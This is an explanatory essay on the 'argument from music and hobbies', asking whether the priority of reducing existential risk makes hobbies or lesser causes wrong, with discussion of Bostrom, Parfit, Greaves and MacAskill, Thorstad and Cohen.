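# Existential Risk and the Argument from Music and Hobbies

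## What is the argument from music and hobbies?

The argument from music and hobbies is a reply to people who hold that reducing the risk of human extinction takes priority over other good works. Playing an instrument or keeping a garden matters far less than humanity's survival, yet almost nobody thinks these activities are wrong. People draw quite different conclusions from this and often fail to distinguish them.

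In one example, A tells B that campaigning for the local hospital is indefensible while humanity is at risk of extinction. B replies that A plays the cello on Sundays, which does nothing to reduce that risk either.

B may be calling A a hypocrite, or pointing out that an activity can be fairly unimportant and still be allowed. Or he may think that extinction cannot have the priority A gives it, because that priority would rule out playing the cello. B's sentence fits all three readings equally well, so A may answer a point B didn't intend. The underlying worry is older than the modern vocabulary (C. S. Lewis preached a wartime sermon on whether students should go on studying), but the present-day version depends on a few terms.

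### The terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The definition goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in *Existential Risks* (2002) applied the term to outcomes that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. He classed a conventional world war, or a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade, as horrible but endurable, because humanity could eventually recover. Philosophers still argue over the details. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves surveys rival definitions and asks, among other things, whether to speak of lost potential or of lost expected value (the value of each possible outcome, weighted by its probability), but B's reply does not depend on the answer.

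The importance of a concern is how much value is at stake, and its urgency is how much value we lose by waiting to act. Suppose astronomers find an asteroid due to strike in three hundred years, and the council votes next Tuesday on closing the hospital. The asteroid is vastly more important, but the vote is more urgent this week, because a campaigner who waits until Wednesday may lose the hospital, while starting an asteroid programme a week late loses next to nothing. When A says that extinction "threatens", she could mean either that it is important or that it is urgent.

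A claim about what does good at the margin is about the effect of the next unit of time or money, given what people already spend. The first ten volunteers in the hospital campaign may save the hospital, but the two-hundredth adds little, because the people they hand leaflets to already have one. So a cause can be hugely important and still be a poor use of the next pound if enough people are already working on it.

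With these terms, we can split A's position into two claims of very different strength. The priority claim is that one more unit of effort or money does the most good when it goes to reducing existential risk. A common reason for this claim, given in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013), is that on many theories of value, even a fairly small reduction in existential risk has enormous expected value. The exclusivity claim is that everyone ought to spend everything they can on reducing existential risk.

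The priority claim is about where good comes from, and it includes no claim about what people ought to do. Exclusivity requires two further premises. The first is that people must always do whatever does the most good, with no allowance for their own lives. The second is that reducing existential risk remains the best use of the next pound even after everyone has given all they have. A person can accept the priority claim and deny both premises.

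However, *The Tyranny of Existential Risk* (2024), a post on the effective altruism movement's discussion forum, comes close to making the exclusivity claim, so the claim is not just a straw man. If the future at stake is unfathomably large, its author finds it hard to justify giving time or resources to any project except preventing threats to that future. The author plainly dislikes this conclusion and considers ten responses, including radical uncertainty about the future, looking after oneself in order to work better, and, as the tenth, accepting the argument as it stands.

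### What B might be arguing

A's rebuke has an argument behind it. Written out, it might go:

1. Reducing existential risk has priority over everything else.
2. If it has priority, spending time on anything else is wrong.
3. Campaigning for the hospital is spending time on something else.
4. So campaigning for the hospital is wrong.

If we replace the hospital with the cello, the same reasoning implies that A is wrong to spend Sundays playing it. If that conclusion is plainly false, A's argument proves too much, meaning that its reasoning would also establish something plainly false. The Slate Star Codex blog post *Proving Too Much* (2013) gives an example. Someone tells an atheist that atheism is untenable because nobody can disprove the existence of God. The atheist can answer that nobody can disprove the existence of Bigfoot either, so by the same reasoning nobody may disbelieve in Bigfoot.

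An objection of this kind shows that something is wrong with an argument without necessarily showing what. In *On Proving Too Much*, the philosopher Moti Mizrahi distinguishes three things a critic might mean by it. The critic may mean that the argument is valid, meaning that its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, and so one of its premises must be false. The critic may instead mean that the premises are true, and so the argument must be invalid. A weaker reading is that the premises give some support to the conclusion but do not settle it. One of Mizrahi's examples is Anselm's proof of God from the idea of the greatest conceivable being, to which the monk Gaunilo replied that the same reasoning would prove the existence of a perfect island. Some readers conclude that Anselm had a false premise, and others that his argument was invalid.

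A's argument, as written above, is valid, so if its conclusion is false, one of its premises must be false too. The premise that the hospital falls outside existential risk is true, as it would be of the cello. So either existential risk lacks the priority A gives it, or its priority does not make everything else wrong. A could instead accept the conclusion, along with what it implies about the cello, and sell the cello.

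B might leave all this alone and talk about A instead. That is the consistency charge:

1. A says that existential threats are so urgent that lesser activities must wait.
2. A plays the cello, which is a lesser activity.
3. Someone who believed what A says, and lived by it, would not play.
4. So A either does not believe what she says or does not live by it.

B's argument targets A herself. If it is sound, B has learned something about A's sincerity or willpower, but nothing about someone who shares her views and never touches an instrument. The argument also doesn't change the probability of extinction. If B concludes from it that A's advice is bad, he is making a *tu quoque* ("you too") argument. In *Whataboutisms*, the philosopher Tracy Bowell (2023) counts it as a fallacy to reject what a person preaches solely because they don't practice it, but she allows that in some contexts an arguer's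 hypocrisy gives a reason not to accept the conclusion.

The permission argument is shorter, and A's character does not come into it:

1. Playing music matters less than human survival.
2. Playing music is permissible.
3. So the fact that an activity matters less than survival does not by itself make it wrong.

B objects to one step in A's reasoning, the step from "matters less" to "wrong". His objection applies to anyone who relies on that step, whether or not they play music. If B is right, A needs another reason to condemn the hospital campaign, and she may have one. B has not shown that the campaign is a good use of his evenings. He has not questioned the priority claim either, and could fully accept it while making this argument.

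With the rejection argument B goes after the priority claim itself:

1. If reducing existential risk had priority, playing music would be wrong.
2. Playing music is not wrong.
3. So reducing existential risk does not have priority.

This is an argument against everyone who holds the priority claim, including a foundation that is deciding where to send its grants and has no free time to justify. It would be remarkable if it were sound, because B would have learned something about where the next pound does most good without considering how likely a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic is, or what anyone could do about either.

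*The Tyranny of Existential Risk* discusses a response that resembles the rejection argument but is aimed instead at utilitarian ethics, the view that the right act is the one that does the most good overall. According to this response, the absurdity of giving up everything counts against utilitarianism. The paper replies that dropping utilitarianism may not help much, because even the plain belief that it is good to save lives when one can leads to heavy demands once future lives are counted.

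The permission argument and the rejection argument share the premise that there is nothing wrong with playing music. In the permission argument, B can still accept that existential risk has priority, but he denies that less important activities are therefore wrong. In the rejection argument, he assumes that this priority would make them wrong, and concludes that existential risk does not have priority. He cannot comfortably hold both arguments, because if mattering less does not make an activity wrong, he needs another explanation of why the priority of existential risk would make music wrong.

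### The fallacy of relative privation

A's opening remark may be faulty regardless of B's reply. Bowell describes the fallacy of relative privation as rejecting an argument by appealing to a more serious problem. People also call it the "not as bad as" fallacy, and calling someone's complaint a "first world problem" can be a case of it. In her example, when President Trump wanted to ban certain flavours of vape pods, a listener texted a radio programme to ask, what about guns?

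Bowell allows for two readings of the listener's comment. The listener may have meant that the vaping ban should not go ahead. If so, the argument probably also relies on a false dilemma, since a government surely has the resources to deal with both vaping and guns. Or the listener may only have wanted to point out how little the president was doing about guns, which is a fair complaint and doesn't assume that vaping should be left alone.

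The dismissive version proves too much in the same way A's argument does. Skeptic Ink's *the dear muslima fallacy fallacy* (2016), a blog post that uses a nickname for relative privation, observes that the reasoning, taken to its conclusion, would mean ignoring every issue except the most pressing one humanity faces. The post also complains that people misapply the label, which matters because comparing a lesser problem with a greater one is often sensible.

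Bowell discusses a good example. Early in the coronavirus pandemic, when the virus had killed a little over 3,000 people, the journalist Owen Jones compared that toll with the seven million people a year who die from air pollution, according to the World Health Organization. He used the comparison to argue that governments should treat the climate crisis, the greater problem, with the same urgency as the virus. He did not argue that they should do less about the virus, and he called action against the pandemic necessary.

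Whether A has committed the fallacy depends on what she meant. If her whole case is that something worse than a hospital closure exists, she has. But she may mean that B has one free evening a week and would do far more good by spending it elsewhere. B can't spend the same evening on two causes, whereas a government can legislate on both vaping and guns. A's claim about how B should use this scarce time needs evidence and may be false, but it is not a fallacy.

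People who commit the fallacy often also accuse their opponent of inconsistency. In *The Hypocrisy Juke*, Russell P. Johnson (2020) describes people who dismiss protesters as hypocrites for not protesting about something else. Black Lives Matter marchers are dismissed for not marching against gang violence, and opponents of abortion for not campaigning against the death penalty. This lets the critic belittle both the cause and the person, and B's remark about the cello can do much the same to A.

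Hobbies mostly escape this sort of attack. Scott Alexander's 2021 Astral Codex Ten post *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?* goes through a series of "instead of worrying about this, worry about that" arguments, most of which pit one serious cause against another and sound bizarre. Telling people to worry about climate change instead of sports and fashion sounds a little less odd to Alexander, but he seldom hears it. He writes that everyone seems to agree that attacking other people's interests, however trivial, is a poor way to raise awareness. This may be why B brings up the cello, a less important activity that A is unlikely to have thought of condemning.

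### An exchange from 2023

A real dispute with the same structure followed a public debate on artificial intelligence, though in that dispute the people worried about extinction were the targets. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* describes the debate, which was the Munk Debate of 22 June 2023 on whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. The scientists Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark spoke for the motion, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell spoke against it.

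Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, wrote a critique of the debate soon afterwards. By his account, Mitchell suggested in both her opening and closing statements that even talking about extinction was a dangerous distraction from present harms such as misinformation and bias. Byrnes answered that by this logic any problem would be a distraction from any other, so climate change would distract from obesity, and obesity from the 6 January attack on the US Capitol. When he meets someone who works on nuclear disarmament, he wrote, his first reaction is to thank them, not to tell them to work on AI.

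He also thought the complaint assumed what the debate was meant to settle. If AI has a greater than 10 per cent chance of causing human extinction within fifty years, as he believes, the subject deserves attention even if it distracts from other serious problems. If the chance is negligible, there is no reason to discuss it, whether or not it is a distraction.

One commenter agreed with much of the critique but not with this part, arguing that priorities matter a great deal. The commenter gave the hypothetical example of a government that spends billions on rescuing one man from Mars while neglecting causes where the money would go much further. The commenter added that bad actors distract the public with unimportant controversies so that nobody notices exploitation, and that it is legitimate to demand some sanity in what gets public attention.

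Byrnes conceded that causes can compete for donations and careers. Someone who donates a tenth of their income and gives all of it to climate change has nothing left to donate to heart disease, he replied, and someone who spends their career on nuclear war can't also spend it on pandemics. He still doubted that Mitchell had reached her view by weighing causes in this way.

Byrnes and the commenter disagreed less than they seemed to. The objection to the Mars rescue is that the same billions would save many more people elsewhere, which is a claim about where extra money does the most good. Byrnes objected to the idea that a problem should go unmentioned because another one is worse. Whether talking about one danger actually draws effort away from another is a factual question, and his examples do not settle it. His remark is close to the permission argument if it is read as a defence of people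 who work on lesser problems. The commenter seems to have heard something nearer to the rejection argument, which denies that some problems should come before others, but Byrnes had not denied that.

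## What does it mean to give existential risk reduction priority?

Much of the case for the priority claim goes back to a comparison that the philosopher Derek Parfit made near the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before, and Parfit asked which of the two differences is greater. He expected most people to choose the difference between peace and the 99 per cent war, since that war kills billions and extinction adds only the last 1 per cent. He thought the difference between the 99 per cent war and extinction was far greater.

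Parfit was counting the loss of humanity's future as well as the deaths. Civilisation is a few thousand years old, and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years. The survivors of a war that killed 99 per cent of people could eventually rebuild, so most of human history might still lie ahead of them. The comparison depends on that recovery. If the remaining 1 per cent could never rebuild, the smaller war would already be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, and the larger war would destroy little more.

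In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom calculates how much a small reduction in extinction risk could be worth. If a billion people live on Earth at any one time for the next billion years, each for a hundred years, there will be 10¹⁶ lives. Lowering the probability of extinction by one-millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would then have an expected gain of 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ lives, or a hundred million. Bostrom concludes that people who act out of impersonal concern for humanity should follow a rule he calls maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

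Bostrom offers maxipok as a rule of thumb and accepts that there are moral ends besides preventing catastrophe. His complaint is mostly about charity. He thinks disinterested altruism is rare and that donors shouldn't waste it on projects that feel good but achieve little. So maxipok applies when A decides where to donate, but it doesn't obviously apply to the Sundays she spends playing the cello, since she never claimed to play for humanity's benefit.

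### What a lover of music stands to lose

Non-utilitarians also have a reason to agree with Parfit. He mentioned people who see little value in the mere sum of happiness and care instead about the sciences, the arts and moral progress. Extinction would end all of these, along with almost anything else people value that needs people to exist. If A loves the cello suites, she presumably hopes that someone will play them in 2300, and nobody will if humanity dies out in 2200. She also loses whatever composers would have written in between. So her love of music gives her a reason to prevent extinction, whatever she thinks about the total amount of happiness.

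The argument gives A a reason to reduce existential risk, but it doesn't establish how strong that reason is. Music needs human survival, but it also needs breathable air, which orchestras don't spend money on. The value of spending another pound on reducing existential risk depends on how much it changes the chance that humanity survives. The argument also works better for people who care about the future of music, who would lose a lot if humanity went extinct in 2200, than for someone who just wants to play this Sunday and would lose nothing. And if A wants humanity to survive partly for the sake of music, she has reason to object to any plan for survival that abolishes music.

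### The best act and the obligatory act

A's rebuke was about what B ought to do, and the priority claim doesn't settle that. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue separately for a claim about which acts are best and a claim about which are obligatory. They define strong longtermism as the view that the most important feature of our actions today is their impact on the far future, which begins roughly a hundred years from now.

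Their axiological claim, which is about value, covers the most important decisions that people face today. They have in mind how a society or a donor spends money that could go to any cause, and how a person chooses a career. They argue that in these decisions, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. Their deontic claim, which is about duty, is that people ought to choose an option of this kind.

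To support the claim about value, Greaves and MacAskill compare what $100 achieves when spent in different ways. Insecticide-treated bednets save a life for about $4,000, so $100 saves about 0.025 lives. The far-future figures depend on how many people will live in the future. Their main estimate is 10²⁴, which allows for space settlement and conscious digital minds. They also use a low estimate of 10¹⁸ and a restricted estimate of 10¹⁴, which assumes that humanity stays on Earth.

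| Lives saved (or equivalent) per $100 | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10¹⁴ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Strengthening healthcare against pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety research and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

On the restricted estimate, only the spending on AI beats the bednets, and the AI figure has the weakest evidence. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that they have no hard quantitative evidence for it. They assume at least a 0.1 per cent chance this century of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction, and they assume that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent 1 per cent of such catastrophes.

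To get from value to duty, Greaves and MacAskill need another premise, that one ought to choose something close to the best option when a great deal is at stake and the sacrifices and moral constraints involved are comparatively minor. Andreas Mogensen rejects a principle of this sort, which he calls the Stakes Principle, in *Staking Our Future*. Karri Heikkinen traces a related problem to the same principle. On some moral views, small benefits to a vast number of people don't add up to a duty, so a tiny improvement in each future person's prospects may not create one. Greaves and MacAskill answer that such views could excuse a Briton in the Second World War from fighting, since one soldier made almost no difference to any other particular person. They concede in a note that their examples don't involve passing up a chance to save identified people, as a choice between present and future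 people may.

They think the duty is clearest when someone has already set money aside to give and is deciding where to send it. It is less clear when someone is deciding how much to set aside. A's duty to give up the cello, if she has one, would be one of the less clear cases.

### Why priority does not mean everything

Suppose a society divides 100 units of money between existential risk reduction, health and music. Spending x units on a cause produces a benefit of a × ln(x), where a is the cause's weight and ln is the natural logarithm. Each doubling of spending adds the same benefit, so each extra unit adds less than the one before. Let the weights be 60 for existential risk reduction, 39 for health and 1 for music, and let current spending be 1, 94 and 5 units, in the same order. A small increase in spending adds benefit at a rate of a ÷ x per unit, which is the slope of the curve.

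| Cause | Weight | Spending now | Slope now | Best spending | Slope then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 60 | 1 | 60 | 60 | 1 |
| Health | 39 | 94 | 0.41 | 39 | 1 |
| Music | 1 | 5 | 0.20 | 1 | 1 |

At current spending, the next unit does about 145 times as much good on existential risk as on health, and 300 times as much as on music. (These ratios hold exactly only for a very small sum. Over a whole unit they come to about 101 and 228, because returns are already falling before the unit runs out.)

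The society should move money to existential risk. But when spending there goes from 1 to 2, the slope halves from 60 to 30, while the slopes for health and music rise as those causes lose money. Moving money helps as long as one slope is steeper than another, so the best division makes all three equal, and a little extra money then does as much good for music as for survival. With these curves, that means spending on the three causes in proportion to their weights of 60, 39 and 1.

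So the priority claim can be true while the exclusivity claim is false. The priority claim can also become false because people have acted on it. This is only limited comfort for B, since in the example music loses four-fifths of its budget and health loses more than half.

Part of the result comes from the choice of function. With a × ln(x), the slope rises without limit as spending falls towards zero, so the best division always gives every cause some money. If we use a × ln(1 + x) instead, which gives the first penny a finite value, the best division is about 60.8, 39.2 and 0.03. If music's weight then falls from 1 to 0.9, music gets nothing. Diminishing returns can eliminate a lead of 300 to 1 at the margin, but they don't guarantee that music keeps a share. That depends on how much good a little music does, and the example assumes a figure for this.

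Greaves and Tarsney (2023) do a similar calculation for the world economy in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*. They assume that money can go either to present consumption or to reducing existential risk, that both have logarithmic returns, and that the world now spends 0.001 per cent of its GDP, or about $1 billion a year, on reducing the risk. If extra money spent on reducing the risk does 10 times as much good as giving it to people who live on about $500 a year, the best level of spending is just under 0.25 per cent of world GDP. If it does 10,000 times as much good, the best level is about 71 per cent, which leaves roughly $3,570 per person per year for everything else.

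Their impression is that some longtermists believe the ratio is 10 or less and others that it is 10,000 or more. People who all accept the priority claim may therefore disagree about whether to spend a small fraction of the world's income or most of it. Greaves and Tarsney also regard the case for logarithmic returns as far from conclusive. Greaves and MacAskill say they aren't sure whether strong longtermism would still be true if the world already spent 10 per cent of GDP on the best long-term projects.

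A society at the upper end might look very bleak. Greaves and Tarsney imagine one in which most people work on preventing extinction, farmers grow just enough rice and beans to feed everyone, and there is no place for the arts or games. They find this somewhat less plausible than a scenario in which direct work on the risks soon has diminishing returns, and the best remaining ways to reduce risk are also good for people now: competent government, good education, and a free, prosperous and happy population. They also doubt that a society could sustain the bleak version, because people would burn out or rebel. Giving up music might therefore be a bad way to prevent extinction, though this is a claim about human psychology and doesn't follow from the priority claim.

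### The small donor

If returns never fell, the society should instead spend everything on the cause with the highest return. Suppose each unit spent on existential risk always produces a benefit of 60, each unit spent on health 39, and each unit spent on music 1. Then all 100 units should go to existential risk, and each unit diverted to health would reduce the total benefit by 21. Existential risk should still get everything even if its benefit per unit were only 40.

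A society doesn't face constant returns, because it can spend enough to use up the best opportunities. For example, by 2012 NASA's Spaceguard Survey had spent $71 million and tracked over 90 per cent of the asteroids near Earth's orbit that are at least a kilometre across. On Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate, each $100 spent on the survey was worth 500 million lives, while each $100 spent on finding the remaining large asteroids would be worth 300,000. That is still an enormous number, but less than a thousandth of the earlier figure.

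Returns are practically constant for an individual donor, because her gift barely moves spending along the curve. If one unit in the example is £1 billion, a gift of £1,000 raises spending on existential risk from 1 unit to 1.000001 and lowers the slope from 60 to 59.99994. Existential risk is still the best use of her next £1,000 after her gift, by almost exactly the same margin.

The economist Steven Landsburg drew the practical conclusion in *Giving your all* (1997), a Slate article. Suppose you plan to give $100 to CARE, which fights hunger, and then $100 to the American Cancer Society. Learning that a stranger had just given to CARE wouldn't make you switch your first gift to the cancer society, because hunger would still be as big a problem as before. Your own first gift does no more to solve hunger than the stranger's did, so it gives you no reason to switch either. If CARE was the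 better choice for the first $100, it is also the better choice for the second. Landsburg suspects that people who split their donations often do so because it feels good.

A donor who doesn't know which charity is best can still choose the gift that does the most good in expectation. Her uncertainty is a reason to split her giving only if she also wants to reduce the chance that it achieves nothing, which is a concern about her own record more than about the people she is helping. A stronger objection to giving to only one charity is that many donors may follow the same advice. If a million do, together they are as big as a society, and the later ones need to check whether the earlier ones have already used up the best opportunities.

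Landsburg's advice is also about how to divide what one gives away. When A buys a new cello string, she isn't donating to the cause of music, so his argument doesn't apply unless we assume that all her money is for doing the most good. It does apply if she sends £50 to the local orchestra *in order to* do the most good. A society that followed the logarithmic example would fund some music, but a small donor in that society who wanted to do the most good would give nothing to music until spending on existential risk had risen a great deal.

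### Whose lives count, and can anyone affect them?

The example assumed a weight of 60 for existential risk. Many critics of the priority claim think the true figure is much lower, and some of them argue from population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy concerning the value of creating people. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. If humanity dies out, the people who would have lived later never exist, so extinction isn't worse for them. On this view, extinction is still bad for the people it kills, but the loss of the vast future that impressed Parfit doesn't make it any worse.

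Greaves and MacAskill cautiously estimate that spending $1 billion would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe by one in 100,000. If the catastrophe would kill eight billion people, that saves 80,000 lives in expectation, or 0.008 lives per $100, about a third of what bednets achieve. This assumes a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe. If the chance is 1 per cent, the low end of the 1 to 10 per cent range they attribute to experts, the figure rises to 0.08, about three times what bednets achieve. So someone who ignores future people could still accept the priority claim, but only if they thought the risk fairly high.

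Greaves and MacAskill also reply that some catastrophes, such as a permanent dictatorship, leave a huge population living badly. Preventing them improves life for people who will exist in any case, which Greaves and MacAskill think most plausible views in population ethics will count as good. This reply supports their case for the far future more than it supports the case for preventing extinction.

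Tiny probabilities raise a different worry. Suppose you can save a thousand people for certain, or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble has a thousand times the expected value, but if you take it, you will almost certainly save no one. Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it requires gambles like this however small the probability gets. Greaves and MacAskill regard fanaticism as one of the most plausible ways for their argument to fail. They reply that theories that avoid fanaticism also have strange implications. Imagine a series of gambles, each with a slightly smaller chance of winning than the last and a much bigger prize. Under a non-fanatical theory, you must at some point reject the next gamble, however big its prize.

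They add that the probabilities aren't so tiny for a society. People wear a helmet to cycle 35 miles, which carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and spending $1 billion on AI safety is more likely than that to prevent a catastrophe. However, someone who gives $10,000 of that billion changes the probability by only one in ten billion. This is awkward because Landsburg's small donor, who has the clearest reason to give everything to one cause, is also the least likely to make any difference.

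Other critics doubt that anyone can foresee what will help. Greaves and MacAskill imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, who might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, without thinking of the benefits of science. They reply that extinction is unusually predictable in one respect. The effects of most actions fade or become impossible to trace, but extinction lasts, because humanity won't evolve a second time. Preventing extinction would therefore have lasting effects, but we would still need to know which projects would prevent it. Greaves and Tarsney, for example, can't say whether faster economic growth would raise or lower existential risk. More targeted work is easier to defend, and Greaves and MacAskill think it too pessimistic to suppose that AI safety research is as likely to backfire as to succeed. Even so, they list the difficulty of foreseeing effects among the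 weakest points in their case.

### Thorstad's three mistakes

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) accepts several assumptions that favour the priority claim, including that a future is better the more total welfare it contains, but he disputes the arithmetic. The journal *Ethics* published the paper in 2024 as *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*.

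Bostrom reached his hundred million lives by multiplying a 10⁻⁸ reduction in existential risk by all 10¹⁶ future lives. But those lives are spread over ten million centuries, and humanity has to survive each century to reach the next. If the risk per century is r, the chance of surviving N centuries is (1 − r)ᴺ. To have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of surviving ten million centuries, humanity needs a risk below about two in a million per century. Many longtermists put the risk this century at 15 to 20 per cent, roughly a hundred thousand times higher. So Thorstad thinks it is misleading to call Bostrom's reduction small. People alive now can lower the risk in this century and perhaps the next few, but can do much less about the millions after that.

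Thorstad also thinks it is a mistake to ignore the other dangers humanity faces. He uses a 2017 study in which Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered spending $250 billion to cut the risk of biological catastrophe by 1 per cent. They assumed that humanity would otherwise last a million years, and on one of their models the spending saves a year of life for between $18 and $50. If the total risk from all sources is instead a constant 20 per cent per century, humanity can expect only about four more centuries (0.8 ÷ 0.2), and the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the spending also lowers biological risk only in this century, the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000. Thorstad's benchmark, based on the best global health charities, is about $100 per year of life.

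His result depends on the numbers he puts in. With a total risk of 1 per cent per century, the last range falls to between $1,800 and $5,000, and on the most alarming of the three models of biological risk it is $13 to $50, which beats the benchmark. Oddly, the more dangerous A thinks every century will be, the less she gains by helping humanity through this one, because another danger will probably end humanity soon afterwards.

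The third mistake is to assume the Earth will stay full. Thorstad cites the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears, who project that if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, no more than twenty to thirty billion more people will be born. If we put thirty billion lives into Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures for AI, $100 saves 0.03 lives, only slightly more than the 0.025 it saves when spent on bednets.

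A longtermist can reply that optimistic possibilities dominate an expected value even when they are unlikely. A one-in-a-thousand chance that humanity becomes safe and goes on to have 10¹⁴ more lives is worth 10¹¹ lives in expectation, more than the 4 × 10¹⁰ that Thorstad calculates for an Earth with ten billion people and a constant 20 per cent risk. Thorstad accepts that the value of reducing risk could stay high on the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that existential risk is high now but will become very low if humanity survives the present period. But the less likely that safe future is, the more the reply relies on small chances of enormous gains, and the more it invites the complaint about fanaticism.

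### Surviving well

MacAskill and Assadi (2026), who share Bostrom's concern for the long term, argue in *Against Maxipok* that his rule relies on an assumption they call Dichotomy, that possible futures cluster at two extremes, very good and close to worthless. If that were true, avoiding catastrophe would secure nearly everything worth having. They think that early decisions, such as which values people build into advanced AI or how they design the first global institutions, could leave civilisation permanently better or worse without destroying it.

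In an example from the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from 1 per cent to zero, but also lock in authoritarian control and lower the value of all future civilisation by 5 per cent. Maxipok favours the government because it makes an OK outcome certain. But if the best future has a value of 100, the status quo has an expected value of 99 and the world government only 95.

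Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* also addresses whether strong longtermists should focus solely on existential risk. It cites an even stronger statement by Bostrom, who once wrote that for a certain kind of utilitarian, minimising existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". If MacAskill and Assadi are right, the next pound might sometimes do more good by improving the world that survivors inherit than by making survival more likely, and the priority claim would then be false. That would give B's argument little support, because MacAskill and Assadi's objection has nothing to do with whether A may play the cello.

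## Does making time for music show that someone doubts the danger?

When B brings up A's cello, he may be claiming that she doesn't believe humanity is in danger, that she believes it but lacks the will to act on it, or that she is breaking a principle she holds. The first two can't both explain why she spent a particular Sunday playing, because if she doesn't believe in the danger, she isn't failing to act on a belief in it.

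To show that A doubts the danger, B has to point to conduct that is much rarer among people who believe in it than among people who don't. To show that she is weak-willed, he has to know what she thinks she should be doing on Sundays. She is weak-willed if she has resolved three times to sell the cello and spend the hours on pandemic research, and still plays with a bad conscience. But if she thinks the hours are hers to spend, the same playing isn't weakness. If B accuses her of weakness, he also concedes that she is sincere.

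B can't show that A has breached her principle without knowing what it is. Her Sundays with the cello breach the exclusivity claim but not the priority claim. B's best case rests on A's rebuke to him about the hospital campaign, since a principle strong enough to rule out the campaign seems to rule out the cello too. Without that rebuke, her Sundays would be very weak evidence of a breach.

### Hypocrisy and truth

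A doctor who smokes can be right about smoking, and may know more about it than her patients do. But hypocrisy can be a reason for doubt, as Bowell allowed, and it could be one here in a few ways.

B may fear engineered pandemics only because A, a virologist, says they are likely. Evidence that she doesn't believe this would then remove his reason for fear, but it wouldn't show that engineered pandemics are unlikely. He should ask another virologist.

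A's failure could also be evidence that the principle is hard to follow. If people who have sincerely held the exclusivity claim for years all keep their hobbies, it is probably a poor rule for everyone else. That counts against the rule as practical advice, but it isn't evidence about the probability of extinction.

Hypocrisy matters most when a speaker demands of others what she won't do herself. A wants B to give up his evenings while she keeps her Sundays, so he can fairly refuse to take that reproach from her. But suppose the same criticism comes from a neighbour who has sold her own cello and now spends every evening on pandemic prevention. B can't accuse her of hypocrisy, so he would have to explain why the hospital campaign is defensible. He could have given A the same explanation.

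### Cohen's rich egalitarians

The philosopher G. A. Cohen asked a similar question about money. As a child he knew members of the Communist Party who were "fabulously rich", and he wrote that he couldn't attribute a consistent set of ideas to them. In *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?*, Cohen (2000) goes through the excuses open to people who believe in equality and keep their wealth. They can say that private giving makes too little difference, or that enforcing justice is the state's job. They can also say that the real injustice is inequality of power, which charity cannot remove, or that giving so much would be an unreasonable psychological burden.

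People who offer these excuses think their principle, properly understood, lets them keep the money, so they aren't confessing to weakness. Cohen disagreed. *If You're an Egalitarian, You Shouldn't Be So Rich* (2020), a post on 200 Proof Liberals, summarises his view as being that someone with excess income ought to donate it if the state is unlikely to redistribute it. The post announces a paper by Chris Freiman and a co-author, who accept this conclusion and think the case against the rich egalitarian is considerably stronger than Cohen's. In *If You're a Libertarian, How Come You're So Rich?*, Macleod (2012) is more forgiving towards the rich socialist, whose position is close to the rich egalitarian's. He argues that the problem looks easier to solve on a nuanced view of what it takes to be adequately faithful to one's political principles.

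A could borrow some of these excuses, but any that justifies her cello playing also weakens her rebuke of B. She can't easily say that her Sundays would make too little difference to matter, because if a reduction in risk as small as Bostrom's 10⁻⁸ is a reason for B to change his plans, it is a reason for her too. She could say that preventing extinction is the job of governments, but then B needn't do it either. The psychological burden is probably her best excuse, but B can use it just as well.

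A is also easier to defend than Cohen's rich egalitarians, because her cello playing doesn't endanger humanity, while their wealth is part of the inequality they condemn. She would be more like them if she campaigned against engineered pandemics while running a careless virus laboratory. Cohen's conclusion is about *excess* income, so even a strict version of it, applied to time, would leave A some for herself, and B would need to say how much is excess.

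Paul writes in *Paradoxes of Egalitarianism* that people encounter this gap between belief and behaviour almost daily in market societies, and wonders why hardly anyone besides Cohen had commented on it. But the more common the gap is among sincere egalitarians, the less we can infer from a large house about whether its owner is one of them.

### How much a cello reveals

Suppose B starts out thinking A is equally likely to believe in the danger or doubt it. The percentages in the second and third columns are invented for illustration.

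| What B sees | Believers who do this | Doubters who do this | B's new probability that A believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plays music | 90% | 95% | 48.6% |
| Never plays music | 10% | 5% | 66.7% |
| Saves for a distant retirement | 50% | 90% | 35.7% |
| Doesn't save | 50% | 10% | 83.3% |

The last column depends on the ratio of the two before it, which is the share of believers who behave this way divided by the share of doubters who do. B multiplies his starting odds that A is sincere by this ratio. For music the ratio is 90 ÷ 95, or about 0.95, so even odds hardly change. For retirement saving it is 50 ÷ 90, or about 0.56, so the odds fall by nearly half. If B had started out 90 per cent sure that A was sincere, seeing her play music would lower that to 89.5 per cent, and seeing her save for retirement would lower it to 83.3 per cent.

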